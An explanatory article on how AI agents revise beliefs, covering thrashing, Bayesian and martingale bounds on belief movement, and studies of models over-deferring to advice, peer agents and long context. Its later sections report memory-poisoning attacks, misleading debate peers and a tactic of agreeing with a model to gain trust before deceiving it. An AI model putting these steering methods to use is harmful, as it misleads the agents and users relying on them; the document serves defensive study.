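# Limiting how quickly AI agents revise their beliefs, and requiring corroboration first

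## What does it mean for an AI agent to hold a belief, revise it and thrash?

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, with a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text) choosing each step, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. To choose well, the agent relies on claims about its surroundings, for example which database a project uses or who may approve a payment. Some of the new messages it receives will contradict those claims. An agent that adopts every new statement can swing back and forth between two positions, and anyone who can get a message to it can steer it. The two main protections are limiting how fast or how often the agent changes its beliefs and requiring independent support before a change.

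"Thrash protection" is not a settled research term, though it would be a natural name for both limiting how quickly an agent revises its beliefs and requiring corroboration first. Relevant work uses terms such as belief stability, evidence gating (blocking a belief change unless it comes with a specified kind of evidence) and defence against memory poisoning (the planting of false content in an agent's long-term memory). The older theory behind this work is called belief revision. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of that theory, defines belief revision as the process by which an agent modifies its beliefs when new information contradicts them.

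Suppose a coding assistant is working on a company's software. Several reports from trusted developers have made it 95% confident that the project uses PostgreSQL, a database that stores data in tables. Then it starts seeing reports that the team has moved to MongoDB, which stores data as documents and needs quite different code. Some of these reports are true, but an attacker has planted others, perhaps in a comment on a bug report, to make the assistant write code that fails. The assistant has to pick one database every time it writes a query, and true and planted reports can look exactly alike.

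### Where an agent's beliefs sit

In this setting, a belief is a claim that an agent stores or carries in its context and acts on, with or without a stated probability. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, ask whether language models have one set of beliefs at all, or whether they express the beliefs of different agents depending on the context. We can study the coding assistant without settling that question. If a stored note reading "database: PostgreSQL" leads it to write PostgreSQL queries, the note counts as a belief.

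Such claims can sit in three places, which *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes as parametric memory, working memory and external memory. Parametric memory is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. They hold general knowledge, such as how PostgreSQL works, but not a decision the team made last week, because they stay fixed after training unless developers change them. Such changes last across sessions, but *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes this kind of memory as often less transparent and harder to edit safely than memory outside the model.

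Hase and colleagues tested whether such an edit also changes related facts correctly. They trained a language model from scratch on noisy sentences generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fitted a statistical model to the same data to show how an ideal learner would reason. They then edited facts in the language model and compared its probabilities for related facts with the ideal learner's. The two consistently diverged. The experiment used a simplified world and a purpose-built model, so it gives no error rate for a commercial assistant, but it suggests that changing one fact in the weights falls well short of revising related beliefs as an ideal learner would.

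The context window is the text the model can process at one time, which includes instructions, the conversation so far and the output of tools. According to Liang and colleagues, models attend more to the beginning and end of this text than to its middle, so the position of a statement can affect whether the agent acts on it. The window also empties when a session ends, and enlarging it does not prevent this. As *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a longer context provides no storage that persists between sessions.

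Long-term memory fills this gap. It consists of files or databases outside the model, from which the agent reloads material as needed. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides memory into three operations. Formation turns raw material, such as a tool's output, into a candidate for storage. Evolution merges the candidate into what the memory already holds, and may resolve conflicts or discard entries. Retrieval selects what the model sees before its next action. A false report about MongoDB can do damage during any of these operations, but a rule about revising beliefs applies mainly to evolution.

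Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, already follows this pattern. According to its documentation, each session begins with a fresh context window, into which the program loads the user's written instructions and notes the assistant wrote for itself. In these notes, the assistant leaves out anything it can derive from the code and records information the code does not reveal, such as project decisions. The code would usually show that a project has switched databases, but it may not show a switch that is planned or half-finished, in which case the assistant depends on what people tell it.

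GitHub (2026) built a memory for its Copilot agents in which each stored fact cites particular lines of code, and the agent is prompted to check those lines before using the fact. The company later turned the feature on by default for individual paying users (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). GitHub's engineers tested the design by planting memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. They report that the agents caught the contradictions in every case, but don't say how many cases they tested. A false memory would be harder to catch if an attacker could also plant a file that supports it.

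An agent can also store a claim without acting on it. *Operative Contexts*, a paper on agent memory, reserves the term "operative context" for the information that guides an agent's behaviour, rather than everything in storage. The difference matters when memory contains a contradiction. Anthropic warns that if two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. An assistant with one note for PostgreSQL and another for MongoDB could therefore write code for PostgreSQL on Monday and MongoDB on Tuesday, without receiving any new information in between.

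Protections against this kind of instability mostly act on the context window and long-term memory, where messages arrive during use and a designer can inspect and block changes.

### How strongly an agent believes something

The classical theory treats belief as all or nothing. In the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985, an agent's beliefs form a set of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* lists three ways to change the set. Expansion adds a sentence, contraction removes one, and revision adds a sentence while removing whatever would make the set inconsistent. A rule called Success requires that the new sentence always belong to the revised set. If a designer applies such an operation to every incoming message, the result is last-write-wins, a memory rule under which the newest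 statement always replaces the older one. (Later logics drop Success and let an agent reject new information.)

The coding assistant needs to distinguish a belief in PostgreSQL that rests on one passing remark from one that rests on ten careful reports. It can do this with credence, the probability between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a claim, but not with all-or-nothing belief. Hase and colleagues take Bayesian reasoning, which governs how credences should respond to evidence, as the gold standard for belief revision, though they grant that applying it is not always straightforward.

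Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the credence divided by one minus the credence. The assistant's 0.95 corresponds to odds of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1 in favour of PostgreSQL. The rule is then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose that a report of a move to MongoDB is four times as likely to appear when the project has moved as when it has not. For the claim "the project uses PostgreSQL" the ratio is then 1/4. One report takes the odds from 19 to 4.75, and the credence from 0.95 to about 0.83. The assistant should be less sure than before, and it should go on writing for PostgreSQL.

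Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim are the natural logarithm of its odds, so a credence of 0.5 has log-odds of zero. The assistant starts at ln 19, about 2.94, and each report subtracts ln 4, about 1.39. Its log-odds are 1.56 after one report, 0.17 after two (a credence of 0.54), and −1.21 after three (a credence of 0.23), so it takes three reports for the assistant to favour MongoDB. The reports can be added this way only if they are independent. If the second and third developers repeated what the first one told them, their messages add little or no evidence.

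Much also depends on the factor of four, which is an assumption here. An attacker who plants reports of a move makes them more common in projects that have not moved, which lowers the factor. If these reports were equally common in both kinds of project, the factor would be one, and a report would give no information about whether a project had moved.

Real assistants rarely do this arithmetic explicitly. GitHub's published sample memory has fields for a subject, a fact, its citations and a reason, but none for a probability. It is also not obvious where to find one in the model itself. Hase and colleagues observe that a language model can express uncertainty in its wording or in the probabilities it assigns to the next word, and that it is unclear which of these a model editor should adjust. The Bayesian figures are therefore best used to measure how far an agent should have revised its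 belief, not to describe how it works internally.

### A fixed fact and a changed one

The calculation so far assumes that the project's database stays the same while the assistant learns more about it. News that the database has changed calls for different treatment. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), the computer scientists Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguished revision, which takes in new information about a static world, from update, which brings stored beliefs into line with a world that has changed. A payroll office makes an update when it raises an employee's salary by 5%. They argued that the AGM rules need drastic modification to describe updates.

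The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between revision and update with a table that initially holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. Someone who hears that the table holds a book should revise their beliefs and conclude that no magazine is there. If they hear instead that a person has since put a book on the table, this is an update, and they should not rule out the magazine because it may already have been there. Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed distinguishing the two by attaching a time to each sentence. The coding assistant can then store both "PostgreSQL in January" and "MongoDB in October", because they do not contradict each other.

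Limiting the speed of belief changes and requiring corroboration suit revision, where new evidence concerns a fact that hasn't changed. If an assistant has ten old reports that a team uses PostgreSQL and one new report that it uses MongoDB, the ten should count against the one. Waiting for a second source delays the assistant somewhat, but if its belief was wrong, further evidence will keep moving it towards the truth. The same rule works badly if the team has actually migrated. If the team moved on Monday, the ten earlier reports were all correct, but they are weak evidence of what it uses on Tuesday. Requiring the new report to outweigh them lets outdated evidence delay the change, and in the meantime the assistant writes code for a database that the team has abandoned.

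The assistant cannot reliably tell a revision from an update, so it cannot protect beliefs against revisions while letting updates through. "The project uses MongoDB" might correct an old mistake, report a recent move, or be a lie. An attacker has good reason to write "we moved on Monday", since a claim of change does not have to dispute any earlier evidence. *A knowledge-based framework for belief change, Part II* (1994) showed that Katsuno and Mendelzon's account of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. Their distinction between revision and update is still worth keeping, even for a designer who adopts none of their rules.

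### Thrashing

The word "thrash" comes from operating systems. Computers in the 1960s kept the pages a program was using in fast main memory and the rest on a slower drum or disk, fetching a page when the program needed it. Denning (1968), in *Thrashing*, used the term for the severe loss of performance caused by too much of this swapping. When the running programs together need more main memory than the machine has, they push out pages that other programs are about to need, and the machine spends its time moving pages and gets little work done.

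Denning showed why the collapse is sudden. If m is the probability that a memory reference is to a missing page and T is the time needed to fetch that page, a program spends 1 / (1 + mT) of its time on useful work. He took a T of 10,000 memory cycles as typical of the fastest rotating storage of the day. With that T, a program runs 91% of the time if one reference in 100,000 is to a missing page, but only 9% of the time if one in 1,000 is. He proposed admitting a program only when main memory had room for the pages it was actively using, and shortening the fetch time.

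Denning wrote about pages of memory, so applying "thrashing" to beliefs is an analogy. For an agent, thrashing means repeatedly reversing a belief when the evidence received doesn't justify it. An assistant that rewrites forty files for MongoDB, changes them back an hour later and then starts again wastes effort much as Denning's machine did, and in both cases the waste depends on how much work each switch takes. The analogy leaves out truth, because moving a page to and from the drum doesn't make it any worse, whereas an agent that reverses itself without reason will act on a false belief part of the time.

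Suppose the coding assistant receives four independent messages, alternately favoring MongoDB and PostgreSQL, each with a likelihood ratio of four in its own direction. Its credence in PostgreSQL should fall from 0.95 to 0.83 after each message for MongoDB and return to 0.95 after each message for PostgreSQL. Because its credence stays well above 0.5, the assistant should keep PostgreSQL throughout, whereas under last-write-wins it would change databases four times.

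A credence that hovers around 0.5 is harder to classify. The evidence may justify each small change, but an agent that acts on whichever side currently seems more likely will keep reversing course. Hysteresis addresses this by setting a higher threshold for adopting a new belief than for keeping the current one.

An agent can be right to reverse a belief more than once. If a team moves from PostgreSQL to MongoDB in March and returns in June because the migration failed, an assistant should change its belief about which database the team uses both times. Counting reversals is therefore a poor test for thrashing without a standard for what the evidence warranted. Probability theory supplies part of that standard by bounding how much a rational agent should expect its credence to move in total.

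Slow drift differs from thrashing because the assistant changes its mind only once. A long series of weak or repetitive messages might lower its credence in PostgreSQL from 0.95 to 0.90, then to 0.84, and eventually below 0.5, without any step large enough to attract attention. A cap on the size of each step would not stop this. A single planted message that permanently switches the assistant to MongoDB is not thrashing either, though it exploits the same readiness to believe the latest statement.

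Stubbornness is the opposite failure to thrashing. A stubborn assistant keeps writing for PostgreSQL even after the developers confirm the move to MongoDB one after another and the configuration files point to it. A strict enough limit on revision will turn an agent that would otherwise have thrashed into a stubborn one.

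## How do language-model agents go wrong when they revise too readily?

Thrashing starts with a readiness to change a belief on weak grounds. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 found this readiness in many language models, whether the new material was a long document, a piece of advice or the opinions of other models. (Models sometimes revise too little as well, and one of these experiments found both faults in the same model.)

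### Beliefs that shift as text accumulates

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a conversation or some reading. They recorded the side each model picked (its stated belief) and the action it chose in a task where each option implied a side (its behaviour). Picking a vegan restaurant, for example, implies support for veganism.

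In one set of tests, a second model argued with the first about safety questions and moral dilemmas. In the other set, the model read up to 80,000 words on political and historical figures, or searched the web for such material, without anyone trying to persuade it. It then answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control. The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs and actions that changed.

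| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

GPT-5 changed even more of its stated beliefs, 72.7%, when the other model spent ten rounds supplying facts for the opposite view. Web research had less effect than reading, and GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated beliefs after doing it. Geng and colleagues point out that the research agent collected short excerpts and summaries, which added much less text to its context window.

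Behaviour also changed, but differently from stated beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40.0% of its actions after debate but only 24.9% of its stated beliefs, so an operator who checked only its opinions would have missed part of the change. Stated beliefs also changed early in a conversation, while behaviour kept changing over further rounds.

Not all of these changes were mistakes, since a moral dilemma has no agreed answer and some of the arguments may have been good. The changes after reading are harder to justify because of a further test, in which Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers after reading the complete conservative texts, and the same share with 200 of the most relevant sentences missing. They conclude that the general framing of a text affected the answers more than any specific information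 in it. However, Grok 4 also changed 90.0% of its answers when it read only those 200 sentences, and the test covered just ten survey topics, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Advice that counts for too much

It is hard to say how far a debate about ethics should change anyone's mind, but Bayes' rule gives the right response to advice from a source of known accuracy. In work at Google DeepMind and University College London, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used that rule to test several models in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*.

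The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They gave it 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had picked one of the two, and asked for a final answer. The other model was fictitious. Gemma could see its own first answer in half the trials, and the researchers blanked it out in the rest.

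When the advice opposed its first answer, Gemma switched answers in 85.0% of trials where its first answer was hidden and 39.2% where it was visible. Across all trials, including those with agreeing advice or none, the rates were 32.5% with the first answer hidden and 13.1% with it visible.

When there are two options, Bayes' rule favours switching to an adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than one's confidence in one's own answer. Gemma switched far more readily than the rule justifies when its first answer was hidden.

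| Adviser's stated accuracy | Bayes' rule favours switching below a confidence of | Gemma switched more often than not below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma usually deferred to an adviser who disagreed with it, even when it was 75% confident in its own answer and the adviser was right only 50% of the time on a two-way question, which is no better than chance. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while agreeing advice moved it only 1.095 times as far. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to 63%, so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would lower its confidence to 37%, and it would switch.

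Gemma was less likely to change its answer when it could see it, because seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 0.21. This boost was unjustified, since the answer contained no new information about the city. After correcting for it, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma still gave opposing advice about twice as much weight as it should. GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight. The researchers could not make the same comparison for OpenAI's o1-preview because it does not expose its probabilities.

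### Following other agents

Agents increasingly work in groups, where much of what they read comes from other models. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) measured how other agents' answers affect a model's own, using BenchForm, a set of 3,299 reasoning questions. A model answers each question alone, then again after six scripted agents agree on an answer. The conformity rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong.

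Weng and colleagues tested eleven models and reported averages for the largest in each of five families. These models gave up 23.5% of their correct answers when six other agents gave a wrong answer in a single round. The share rose to 31.3% when the other agents had answered correctly in earlier rounds. It also rose with the number of earlier rounds. Llama 3 70B, for example, gave up 33.9% of its correct answers after one earlier round and 44.4% after five.

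The highest rate, 47.2%, came from a condition in which the other agents had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer. The models were abandoning correct answers that everyone else now shared, so calling this conformity is misleading. The other agents' bad record was a reason to ignore their answers, but hardly a reason for a model to abandon its own.

Larger models changed their correct answers less often. When six agents gave wrong answers, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 abandoned 95.3% of its correct answers, while the 72-billion-parameter version abandoned 28.9%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

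A benchmark called KAIROS also counts the benefits of listening to others. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025), small Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models answered 3,000 questions alone and then among other agents, some of whom supported their answer and some of whom opposed it. Song and colleagues call the share of correct answers a model keeps its resistance (R), and the share of wrong answers it corrects its utility (U). If it was right on a fraction p of the questions at first, then

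change in accuracy = (1 − p) × U − p × (1 − R)

A hypothetical model that starts with 70 correct answers out of 100, then keeps 70% of them and corrects 20% of its errors when it revises, would lose 21 correct answers and gain 6, ending with 55. Song and colleagues found in their tests that models also typically lost more correct answers than they gained.

The models also deferred more to agents that had agreed with them before. In KAIROS, an agent's trust level depends on how often its past answers matched the model's own, whether or not those answers were right. When other agents argued for the most plausible wrong answer, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 kept 67.5% of its correct answers if those agents had never agreed with it, and 54.0% if they always had. Someone who wanted to mislead such a model could therefore begin by agreeing with it. Past agreement also made the model more willing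 to accept corrections, raising utility from 67.1% to 72.5% when the opposing agents gave the right answer.

Discussion can even leave a model more confident in an answer than anyone in the group was at the start. In classical models of opinion, discussion works by averaging, so agents that begin with credences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 can never go above 0.7. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested this with groups of three copies of the same model. The copies diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, then revised their answers over five rounds, each reading one other copy's answer. In 77% of the runs with Llama 3.1 70B, at least one copy's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the group's highest starting value. The same happened in 23% of runs with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b.

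Pokharel and Dantu explain the rise by a hidden anchor, an opinion that the model never states but keeps moving towards:

new opinion = old opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + β × (anchor − old opinion)

The estimated value of β is about 0.34. If α were 0.3, an agent at 0.60 with a neighbour at 0.70 and an anchor at 0.95 would move to about 0.75, above both its own initial opinion and its neighbour's.

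Agents can be right to leave the initial range. If two agents each move from even odds to 0.70 on independent evidence, they should agree on about 0.84 once they pool it. But three copies of one model reading the same symptoms have little independent evidence to pool. Llama, which moved the most, finished on the correct disease in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the others. The evidence for the anchor is also limited, since Pokharel and Dantu used only ten medical cases. They describe the anchor as close to a single-model phenomenon because it clearly improved predictions of new runs only for Llama.

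### Why agents revise too readily

Agents revise too readily partly because of how they store beliefs. Under last-write-wins, one message is enough to replace a belief, no matter how many reports supported it. Other systems keep the old note alongside the new one, which leaves any conflict unresolved until the agent retrieves its notes. Many of these systems retrieve the notes closest in meaning to the current request, regardless of how well supported they are. A recent planted note about MongoDB may therefore rank above ten careful ones about PostgreSQL.

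The model also predicts its next words from everything in the context window, with no separate step that decides whether a sentence counts as evidence, so a claim can affect the result merely by being there. Models do learn to discount some of what they read, and Gemma switched more often for advisers with higher stated accuracy. But the adviser with 50% accuracy still had an effect when it should have had none, so the discount was too small.

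Agents rarely keep a record of how confident they were. The coding assistant should have kept PostgreSQL after the first report of a move to MongoDB, because it started out 95% confident. If its memory holds only "database: PostgreSQL", it cannot tell whether that entry came from ten reports or one. If it treats the question as open and starts from 50%, the same report lowers its confidence in PostgreSQL to 20%, and it switches to MongoDB. If it forgets its confidence again, a single report for PostgreSQL raises that figure from 50% to 80%, and it switches back, making two changes that a stored confidence level would have prevented.

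Storing the strength of a belief affects how a model uses it. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, As Sami and colleagues (2025) wrote agents' beliefs into their prompts, each with a strength from 1 to 5. They report that these entries influenced how much the agents resisted opposing views in debate.

Finally, an agent can mistake repetitions of an error in its own memory for new evidence. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the persistence of a false entry, where the original stays in memory, from its propagation, where later sessions write the same content into new entries. An assistant that reads one planted comment might store "the team uses MongoDB", write a MongoDB query the next day, and then store a record of that query. By the third session it has several notes that point to MongoDB, all derived from one comment.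 If it counted three such notes as independent reports, they would be enough to make it switch. Yang and colleagues kept retrieved memories out of the material they saved after each session, to stop old notes from being copied directly, but false content could still spread through what the agent did and wrote after reading those notes.

### How readiness to revise lets others steer an agent

Telling an agent to keep an open mind, an obvious remedy for stubbornness, can make it easier to persuade without making it a better judge of arguments. Bilgin and colleagues tested this instruction on three models with 46 cases from professional ethics, using human-written arguments that had won or lost a debate. The more open-minded they told the agents to be, the more often the agents switched from the losing view to the winning one, and also from the winning view to the losing one.

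*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the outcome depends on who does the persuading. Groups of three agents answered difficult mathematics problems, then revised their answers after reading one another's. Every group had two copies of Llama 3.1 70B, and the third member varied. The table covers the first revision. A change counts as harmful if it ends in a wrong answer, even if the previous answer was also wrong.

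| Third member | Honest agents' answers that changed | Changes that were harmful | Honest agents' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of Llama | 12.3% | 89% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b, honest | 42.2% | 35% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-120b, trying to mislead | 44.2% | 90% | 22% |

The agents revised about equally often with an honest newcomer and a dishonest one, but their results differed greatly. Some of the gain from the honest newcomer may reflect gpt-oss-120b being better at mathematics. The pattern was weaker but still present in a group built on GPT-4.1, where the harmful shares were 74%, 59% and 76%.

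With memory poisoning, an attacker doesn't have to take part in a conversation, because a false statement in a document or web page can influence the agent weeks later. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared agents on a benchmark of such attacks and found that those designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements on models from 2026 in *Hidden in Memory*. They studied false memories about a user that have no effect until a relevant request arrives, and measured separately how often an assistant stored one, retrieved it and acted on it.

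The models differed most in how often they stored false memories. When models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories aimed at its conversation, such as invented user preferences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For false memories aimed at an agent's actions, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. The models differed less after storage. On requests related to the false memory, assistants retrieved it at least 90% of the time. Once they had retrieved one aimed at their actions, they acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore resisted false memories mainly by refusing to store them, and much less by doubting those it had already stored.

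Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that, across all stages, attacks succeeded on 41.0% to 73.9% of related requests in conversation, depending on the model, and on 3.0% to 66.0% when the assistant was acting as an agent. The rates on unrelated requests were 5% or lower, so a user might not notice anything wrong for a long time. The researchers also tried attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and planted the memory in 24 of 25 cases on each. Because they chose attacks that had already worked in their tests, this result shows that the attack works on real products but not how often a typical attempt would succeed.

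*MemoryDojo* also found agents susceptible with all five memory systems it tested, across 155 sequences of tasks such as banking and travel booking. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that a false memory changed the answer to the one the attacker wanted in 55% to 67% of cases. The same agents completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly when no false memory was present, so ordinary testing would not reveal the weakness. False content did more damage when it came through tools or other agents than when it came from the user.

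Some of the highest reported success rates call for more caution. An earlier attack, MINJA, reportedly planted false memories more than 95% of the time and changed the agent's behaviour more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that these figures come largely from idealised or controlled settings.

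## How much should a rational agent's beliefs move?

We can use Bayes' rule to check whether the evidence justified each of an agent's reversals, but only if we know the right likelihood ratio for every message. Another check from probability theory requires only a record of the agent's credences. An agent that follows Bayes' rule can expect its beliefs to move a lot only if it also expects to become more certain.

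### Why a rational agent can't predict its own change of mind

Suppose the coding assistant is 95% confident that the project uses PostgreSQL, and checks the team's discussion channel once a week. Each week, a report of a move to MongoDB appears with probability 0.8 if the project has moved and 0.2 if it hasn't, which gives the likelihood ratio of four used earlier. Before it looks, the assistant can work out what it will believe if it finds a report and what it will believe if it doesn't.

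| What the assistant finds | Probability | New credence in PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|
| A report of a move | 0.23 | 0.826 |
| No report | 0.77 | 0.987 |

The agent's expected credence after the check is 0.23 × 0.826 + 0.77 × 0.987 = 0.95, the same as its current credence, because the likely small rise offsets the unlikely large fall.

The same is true of any claim and any kind of evidence. Multiplying the probability of an outcome by the agent's credence in the claim after seeing that outcome gives the probability that the outcome occurs and the claim is true. Adding these products over all possible outcomes gives the probability that the claim is true, which is the agent's current credence.

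A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales* (Leike and Hutter, 2014) describes martingales as models of fair gambles, in which knowing the past doesn't help a player win. Applied to beliefs, this means that if an assistant expects to be less confident next week that a team uses PostgreSQL, it already has reason to be less confident today. The expectation has to be the assistant's own, because a developer who knows that the team has moved off PostgreSQL can predict that the assistant's confidence will fall even when the assistant can't.

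### How much movement to expect

We can measure the uncertainty of a credence p by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when the agent is certain either way. If new evidence changes the credence by d, then

d² = fall in p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p) × d

The expected value of d is zero, so the last term disappears on average. The expected squared change therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty, and adding up the steps gives the same result for any period. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) prove this result in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* and build statistical tests on it. They call the sum of squared changes "movement".

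In the weekly check, both sides come to about 0.0046. A report would raise the assistant's uncertainty from 0.048 to 0.144, and no report would lower it to 0.013. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is slightly below the starting value.

Because uncertainty can't fall below zero, this also limits movement over an agent's lifetime. An agent that starts at 0.5 should expect total movement of at most 0.25, however many messages it reads. A single jump from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.36 to the total.

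An agent may still make such a jump, because the limit applies to the average over the ways the evidence could turn out. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), an earlier working-paper version of the same article, gives the example of someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin to see whether both are heads. If the first toss is tails, her credence drops from 0.25 to zero and her movement is 1/16. If it is heads, her credence rises to 0.5 and then goes to zero or one, for a movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, as the formula requires, but her movement is higher than that in half of the possible histories.

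The coding assistant's credence also moved more than expected, even though the assistant followed Bayes' rule at every step. The four alternating messages took its credence from 0.95 to 0.83 and back twice, a movement of 0.061. The expected lifetime total for an agent starting at 0.95 is 0.0475.

The changes must be squared because the sum of their absolute sizes has no similar limit. Suppose a credence starts at 0.5 and moves up or down by 0.01 with equal probability until it reaches zero or one. This takes 2,500 steps on average, so the credence travels an average total distance of 25, although its expected movement is still 0.25. A fixed budget for total distance would therefore penalise an agent for receiving evidence in small pieces.

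### How often a belief should swing back

Thrashing involves repeated reversals, which we can also count. Say a credence rises when it goes from 0.2 or less to 0.8 or more. Doob's upcrossing inequality limits the expected number of rises. In the form given in *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales* (2014), the gap between the two levels times the expected number of rises is at most the expected shortfall below the lower level. The gap is 0.6 and the shortfall can't exceed 0.2, so an agent should expect at most a third of a rise in its lifetime. According to *Doob's upcrossing estimate*, a documentation page for mathlib, a library of computer-checked proofs, this inequality is central to proving that martingales converge. For an agent that follows Bayes' rule, convergence means its credence eventually settles down.

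Dubins' inequality limits the probability of repeated large rises in credence. Suppose the assistant's credence is 0.2, and let q be the chance that it ever reaches 0.8. If we record the credence when it first reaches 0.8, or its final value if it never does, the average recorded value is at least 0.8 × q. Since the credence is a martingale, that average can't exceed 0.2, so q is at most 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The credence must return to 0.2 before it can rise to 0.8 again, and the same limit then applies. The chance of three or more such rises is therefore at most (1/4)³, or 1 in 64.

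For a credence, the true limit is lower still, because Dubins' version applies to quantities with no upper limit and doesn't count the falls. The credence in the opposite claim, 1 − p, is also a martingale, so each fall from 0.8 to 0.2 also has a chance of at most 1/4. Three rises need two falls between them, which lowers the limit to (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. *On Upcrossing Probabilities* (McDonald, 1977) derives bounds for processes that stay within an interval. *Bounding changes in probability over time* (Davis, 2013) calculates the exact maximum probability of many large changes of mind, without assuming that the observations are independent. The limit therefore still holds when messages are related, provided the agent takes their relationship into account.

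Smaller swings are more common, but they can't continue indefinitely at the same size. According to a comment on the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the probability of moving from 20% to 30% is at most 2/3, and the probability of moving back is at most 7/8. Ten round trips in a row therefore have less than a 1 in 200 chance.

Swings in belief can continue forever if they keep shrinking. Leike and Hutter constructed martingales that, with high probability, cross a fixed level infinitely often by ever smaller amounts. They used this result to show that a method that always selects the model with the shortest combined description of model and data can alternate between two models forever. An assistant that always acts on the more probable database could also keep switching when the evidence is finely balanced, even if its credences are sound, unless it uses hysteresis.

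### Using the bounds as alarms

An operator who logs an agent's credences can use either result as an alarm. Because movement can't be negative, the chance that it reaches some multiple of its expected value is at most one divided by that multiple. For an assistant that starts at 0.95, the chance that total movement reaches 2.4 is therefore at most 2%. The four alternating messages produced total movement of only 0.061, far too little to trigger an alarm. If the assistant's credence had jumped between 0.95 and 0.05 at each message, total movement would have been 3.24.

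For an agent that starts at 0.5, the same calculation gives a 5% cut-off of 5. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a cut-off of about 2.07 is enough, and their numerical work suggests that the true figure is closer to 1.31. Six jumps between 0.2 and 0.8 add up to more than 2.07. The assistant that forgot its confidence and treated the question as open before every report made jumps of this size, so the alarm would catch it by the sixth.

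A check on accuracy might not catch that assistant. Augenblick and Rabin discuss a person who ignores all past signals and bases each credence only on the latest one. Such a person can be well calibrated, meaning that claims given a credence of 80% turn out true 80% of the time, and still never settle on an answer.

The upcrossing alarm is simpler, since the operator only has to count swings between two levels. Three rises from 0.2 to 0.8 should occur for at most 1 in 64 beliefs, but an agent with 1,000 stored beliefs could still produce about 16 false alarms. A limit of 1 in 1,024 lowers the expected number to about one.

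Operators can compare the average movement of many beliefs with the average fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin did this for more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. They also studied prices in a large sports betting market, where movement nearly equaled the fall in uncertainty after they removed very rapid changes. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a national survey of wage expectations and found that average movement was 518% of the average fall in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the excess.

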